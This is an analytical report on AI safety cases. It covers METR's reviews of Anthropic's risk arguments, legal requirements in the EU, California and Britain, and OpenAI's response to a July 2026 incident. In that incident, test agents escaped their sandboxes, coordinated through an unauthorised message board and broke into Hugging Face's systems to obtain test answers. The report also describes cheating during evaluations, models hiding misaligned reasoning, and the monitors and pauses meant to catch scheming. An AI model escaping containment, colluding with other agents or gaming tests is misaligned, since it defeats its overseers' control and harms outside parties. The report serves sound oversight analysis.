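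Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions when models can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. In its February argument, Anthropic concentrated on full automation. Its main evidence on dramatic acceleration was a low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

METR thought the second step was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It did not investigate the step in depth because it lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. This gap matters because a model might be able to automate the search for software vulnerabilities well before it can automate AI research.

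### Why METR still agreed

The review separates three judgements that reviewers often run together. *Adequacy of information* concerns whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly and supplied what it easily could. *Analytical rigour* concerns whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. *Agreement* concerns whether METR believes the claim, on evidence from any source. These were its ratings for the main claims, assuming that Anthropic corrected the survey result:

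| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the conclusion while doubting the claim supporting it because it had other evidence. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

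METR's objections to the survey were therefore undercutting defeaters. They removed the support Anthropic had offered but did not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

The absence of public reports is reasonable evidence about most fields, because many people had tried the model and somebody would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which happens largely inside companies that keep their methods secret.

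How Anthropic reached its conclusion matters even though the conclusion was probably true. The company needs an argument that works before a model is released, when there is no evidence from months of public use. If it used the same kind of survey for a more capable model, it could reach the same conclusion even if that conclusion were false. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, already existed when METR finished its review, and neither the February argument nor METR's agreement applied to it.

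METR's severity ratings can mislead readers about the quality of an argument's reasoning. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. It found no critical issues in the February argument, but said it would have classed some as critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough additional evidence. The same flaw thus gets a milder rating when the reviewer has other evidence for the conclusion. Separate ratings for the reasoning and the conclusion would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the method next time.

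### The two earlier reviews

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage by misaligned models. It agreed with the conclusion both times, but its view of the support changed:

| Argument | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 (October 2025) | Very low but not negligible | Rigorous enough in total |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak without more analysis |
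| Automated research section (February 2026) | Very low | Inadequate |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions METR expected to rely on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning, since such a penalty could teach it to hide the reasoning instead. Anthropic first answered that training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised its report. Over the process, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine.

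This is the clearest evidence that outside review can improve a safety argument. The reviewer uncovered the fact just by asking a question specific enough to make the developer check.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, was more doubtful. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. The model also cheated in 19 runs while METR was measuring its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR did not check the two models in exactly the same way. METR would have been less confident in the risk report's conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

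Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but led METR to expect more undetected problems in the other experiments.

The survey of 16 staff was also the main evidence in this report that the model's autonomous abilities were limited. Anthropic therefore relied on the same weak evidence in two arguments, so the arguments do not independently confirm each other. In March, METR recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible.

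The pilot had been easier to support because Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By February, Opus 4.6 was too capable for much of the internal testing to show its limits. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities weaken as models improve, so METR's growing reliance on outside evidence is unsurprising.

### Choosing the evidence and the reviewer

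METR examined these arguments far more carefully than QinetiQ had examined the Nimrod's safety case. For the pilot, it read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and questioned staff. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. The May review drew on the survey's questions, internal monitoring results and examples of the model's mistakes.

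Much of this material still came from Anthropic's own account of its evidence. In 2025, METR wanted to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A reviewer in this position can find contradictions and weak steps in what it receives, but is unlikely to find an unfavourable result that nobody mentions.

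In both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also veto publication. If a reviewer accepted seven of a developer's arguments and rejected three, and the developer blocked two of the rejections, the public would see seven favourable reviews out of eight. There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto this way. It allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared, and the critical May review was published. But readers should not have to rely on the company's good behaviour to infer that no reviews were suppressed, and METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

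The terms have varied since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company again had a veto. METR (2026) drafted a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

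METR got much better access for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

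These findings support METR's objection that research can speed up considerably before AI fully automates it. They do not show that the February conclusion was wrong, because they concern later and more capable models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was still low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

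The private evidence also showed that Anthropic's public report had left out how close the estimated speed-up was to a factor of two and how uncertain Anthropic was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was compatible with these figures.

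Although METR had better access, the public could not check its result. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate, which is a reasonable concern, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Outsiders must still trust METR's judgement of material that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

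A reviewer also cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. METR can say whether it agrees that a risk is "very low", but the people who would bear that risk have not agreed to the term or to a limit on it.

### What the law requires developers to justify

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts such a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities to consider.

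This is close to a requirement for a safety case, and it would expose some of the gaps METR found. Anthropic's February section on automated research said only that future reports would need to be more comprehensive if the company became less confident of the model's inability. Its section on sabotage gave more specific conditions for reconsidering the argument, including a new model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes.

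The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. But testing a model is different from judging the developer's argument about it, and excellent testers could have examined Opus 4.6 without noticing the missing survey answer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less justification, since developers need not argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they need not use outside evaluators at all. They must also summarize for the state their assessments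 of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It applies when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It does not include faster AI research, which could make all of these more likely.

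Britain has no equivalent law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. It called on the government to close these gaps and proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee noted that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

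The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, a question METR cannot settle. Independent verification would help with the other questions only if the verifier could demand evidence and publish its verdict without the developer's permission.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment of its research speed-up, which METR's readers had not been able to see either. The company did not share it, citing commercial sensitivity. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

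## OpenAI's 2026 sandbox escape and its guidelines for safety cases before training

Most of the arguments METR reviewed concerned models that people were already using. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still testing the models, so a safety case written for their release would have come too late.

OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills internally, with some safeguards reduced so that testers could see everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

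Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) worked together through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on 11 July, an attempt to get the answers to the test. An unreleased model ran 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

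These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Their findings are the best outside evidence about the breach but reveal little about how the activity started, because it began weeks before that period.

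### An unmonitored model

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring where it saw the most risk, on training runs for its most advanced models and on models that its own staff used. Some other runs in which models could use tools went unmonitored.

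This was in effect an inability argument that nobody had to write down: the model could not do much harm, so the test did not need monitoring. But developers test a model's cybersecurity skills to find out how skilled it is, and OpenAI had assumed part of the answer. A developer that monitors only the models it considers dangerous will miss every model it underestimates, however good its monitoring system is.

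Such exemptions are tempting because they save computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

An estimate of what one agent can do is also a poor guide to what 1,200 agents can do. If each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70 per cent. Agents that share a message board can also tell each other what they learn.

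### The training pause

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller runs.

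The breach was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It is therefore hard to tell how long OpenAI would have paused for the breach alone.

The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Buhl and colleagues recommended for safety cases in general.

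The system covers all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. These rules cover much more than the old ones, but a model that OpenAI wrongly judged weaker than Sol could still go unmonitored.

### The September guidelines

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At about the same time, the company announced another pause in training its newest model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The guidelines partly address the York engineers' complaint that AI developers start their safety cases too late.

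According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover how training will discourage misaligned behaviour, how the sandbox will contain the model, and how monitoring will detect problems. The part on training includes tracking whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.

A safety case for the July tests would have required someone to write that the model was not capable enough to need monitoring. A reviewer could then have asked for the evidence.

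That would have helped only if the requirement had applied. The agents were taking a test, so a safety case limited to training would not have covered them. The requirement also applies only to "frontier" runs, and someone has to decide which runs qualify. If that person relies on an estimate of the model's ability, they could exempt a model for the same mistaken reason that OpenAI left one unmonitored.

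### Dissenting reports and vetoes

Once the safety case is complete, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. This process is a remedy for confirmation bias, and it would have had a good chance of exposing the problem in July. A dissenter would naturally ask whether the model might be more capable than the team thought, and a list of the monitored runs would have shown that this run was not monitored.

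However, a dissenter can use only the facts they have. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board, but a dissenter from a different team might not have known about it. A colleague may also be reluctant to delay a project that their managers want to finish.

The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the training run, so the others cannot outvote a well-founded objection. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5 per cent of the time, but a majority will do so only half the time.

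The advantage disappears if all three rely on the same mistaken estimate. By Pachocki's account, the company as a whole had underestimated the model, and the chief scientist is one of the people with a veto. A veto alone, therefore, probably would not have prevented the July breach. It would have been more useful alongside a dissenting report that gave the reviewers a reason to doubt the estimate.

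### Pausing when the facts change

If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all the affected training runs. This provision guards against keeping a conclusion after its support has gone. OpenAI had several opportunities to apply such a rule before the breach, as Jackson and Ford's account shows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
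|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and found cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an automated security alert, another team found evidence of activity linked to the test and the message board |
| 5 July | An outage on the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident |
| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| About a week later | OpenAI worked out what was happening |

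A safety case would have had to claim that the sandbox kept agents off the internet. In May, about six weeks before the breach, a team noticed that agents had internet access, which disproved that claim. This provision would have had the best chance of any of preventing the attack, provided that the rule covered tests and that the team knew a safety case depended on agents having no internet access. Without a written case, each team could treat what it saw as a local fault.

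The guidelines also call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would probably not have helped on 27 June, because a team did investigate the alert. The August rule would have been more effective, since it requires staff to pause unless they can show that the alert is false, and this one was real.

Under the guidelines, senior leaders are also held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident, and auditors get enough access to check the case. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model has generated data or graded other models' work, since its influence could otherwise outlast the model.

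These measures will matter only if OpenAI examines its own decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's technical report on the breach contained so little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. That is a serious gap, because staff noticed signs of the activity three times before the attack, and OpenAI will not learn why nobody connected them by improving its sandboxes.

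### What was in practice by December

The technical safeguards were the furthest along. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, in addition to the monitoring introduced in August. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a new way to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

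Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An automatic stop could have halted the agents that made forbidden use of the internet in May, if the monitoring had covered them.

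The evidence is weaker for the dissenting reports, vetoes and plans to pause when facts change. OpenAI said in September that it was putting its guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. A company can demonstrate a 35-second stop with a drill, but it can show that a veto works only if a senior leader is willing to use it on an expensive training run.

### Why full safety cases remain an aspiration

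OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it says, each advance in ability brings new complex behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is hardest before training, because the model does not exist yet. Developers can study smaller runs, as OpenAI is doing, but they then have to argue that the larger model will behave the same way.

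This is a good reason to expect weak arguments about a future model's aims, but it does little to excuse weak arguments about containment and monitoring, because an engineer can check today which runs the monitoring system covers. The assumption that failed in July was about the model's ability, but such a check would have shown how much depended on that assumption.

Some people at OpenAI wanted more than an aspiration. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. British nuclear operators need a safety case to keep their licences, whereas OpenAI wrote its own guidelines and its executives decide whether a case is good enough.

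### Greenblatt's doubts about high-assurance cases

Well before he helped to investigate the breach, Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI advanced quickly. He defined such a case as a thorough, auditable argument that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was very low, perhaps below 0.25 per cent. He gave companies less than a 20 per cent chance of producing one for AI that outperforms top human experts, if they built that AI within four years.

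A limit of 0.25 per cent is lenient by aviation standards. Greenblatt chose it as roughly the level at which going ahead without further delay would be acceptable under typical moral views. He compared it with ordinary death rates, around 0.2 per cent a year for people under 50 in developed countries, and had some sympathy for a limit of 1 per cent.

Part of his argument is that companies would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable states, and he thought none was likely to manage this in time. The other part concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. If all the evidence were favourable, which he considered only about 15 per cent likely, he might put the chance of scheming at 3 per cent. Getting from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent would take a twelvefold cut. Even a control argument that justified a tenfold cut would leave 0.3 per cent. He also saw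 about a 40 per cent chance that a tenfold cut would be impossible without making the company uncompetitive.

These numbers are the judgements of one person, who counts a scheming model that nobody controls as a catastrophe. But someone who started at 1 per cent would still need a fourfold reduction. The company would also have to convince an auditor, and a model might well be safe even though nobody could demonstrate it.

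In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, AI systems might speed up safety research enough to add six years' worth of work before AI surpassed the top experts. About five of those years would come from systems that made research ten times as fast, but the company would first need good evidence that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

### Whether a company would stop

Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop if it could not make the case, because the pause might have to last many years and competitors would overtake the company. He thought that a company more responsible than its rivals probably should not stop, because it could use its own AI to reduce the risks from theirs. But almost any company can believe it is the responsible one, and he expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way.

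OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. The company delayed valuable research after a breach that killed nobody, and Lehane promised that it would slow or stop again if continuing posed an unacceptable risk. But a two-week pause doesn't show that OpenAI would accept one of several years, and Greenblatt had expected companies to accept short delays. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's similar argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds that none may cross without showing that its safeguards are adequate, but its proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how to pass it.

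### The value of a less rigorous case

Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 paper that divided AI safety arguments into four kinds, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Clymer's example is a model whose copies very rarely turn against people, but any copy that does sends all the others the argument that persuaded it. Tests of single copies would probably miss this. The July agents were pursuing a test score rather than turning against people, but they also shared ideas across separate sandboxes, so it was useful to have thought of this danger in advance.

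Clymer agrees with Greenblatt about the most advanced systems, and does not expect companies to be able to give high assurance about vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. But Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance about some present dangers, such as people misusing models to make weapons. Another expert favours requiring safety cases because a developer that wants to release a potentially unsafe system should have to explain why it is safe enough.

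Greenblatt accepts that a case for a looser limit, such as 5 per cent, would be more feasible. He expects it to serve much the same purpose as an ordinary risk analysis, and worries that asking researchers to argue for safety will distort their judgement. He would rather they looked for clear evidence of danger. Clymer also prefers risk reports in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and it is harder to win political support for them. The two therefore disagree more about whether an incomplete safety case is worth writing than about what companies can prove.

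The July breach is a reason to write a safety case. Even a case far too weak to support a 0.25 per cent limit could have prompted OpenAI to ask which models were unmonitored and why, and answering that did not require an advance in AI research. Greenblatt's strongest objection is that people may run tests for a safety case even if a bad result would not change what the company does. OpenAI already had evidence in May and June that its sandbox was failing, but the tests continued.
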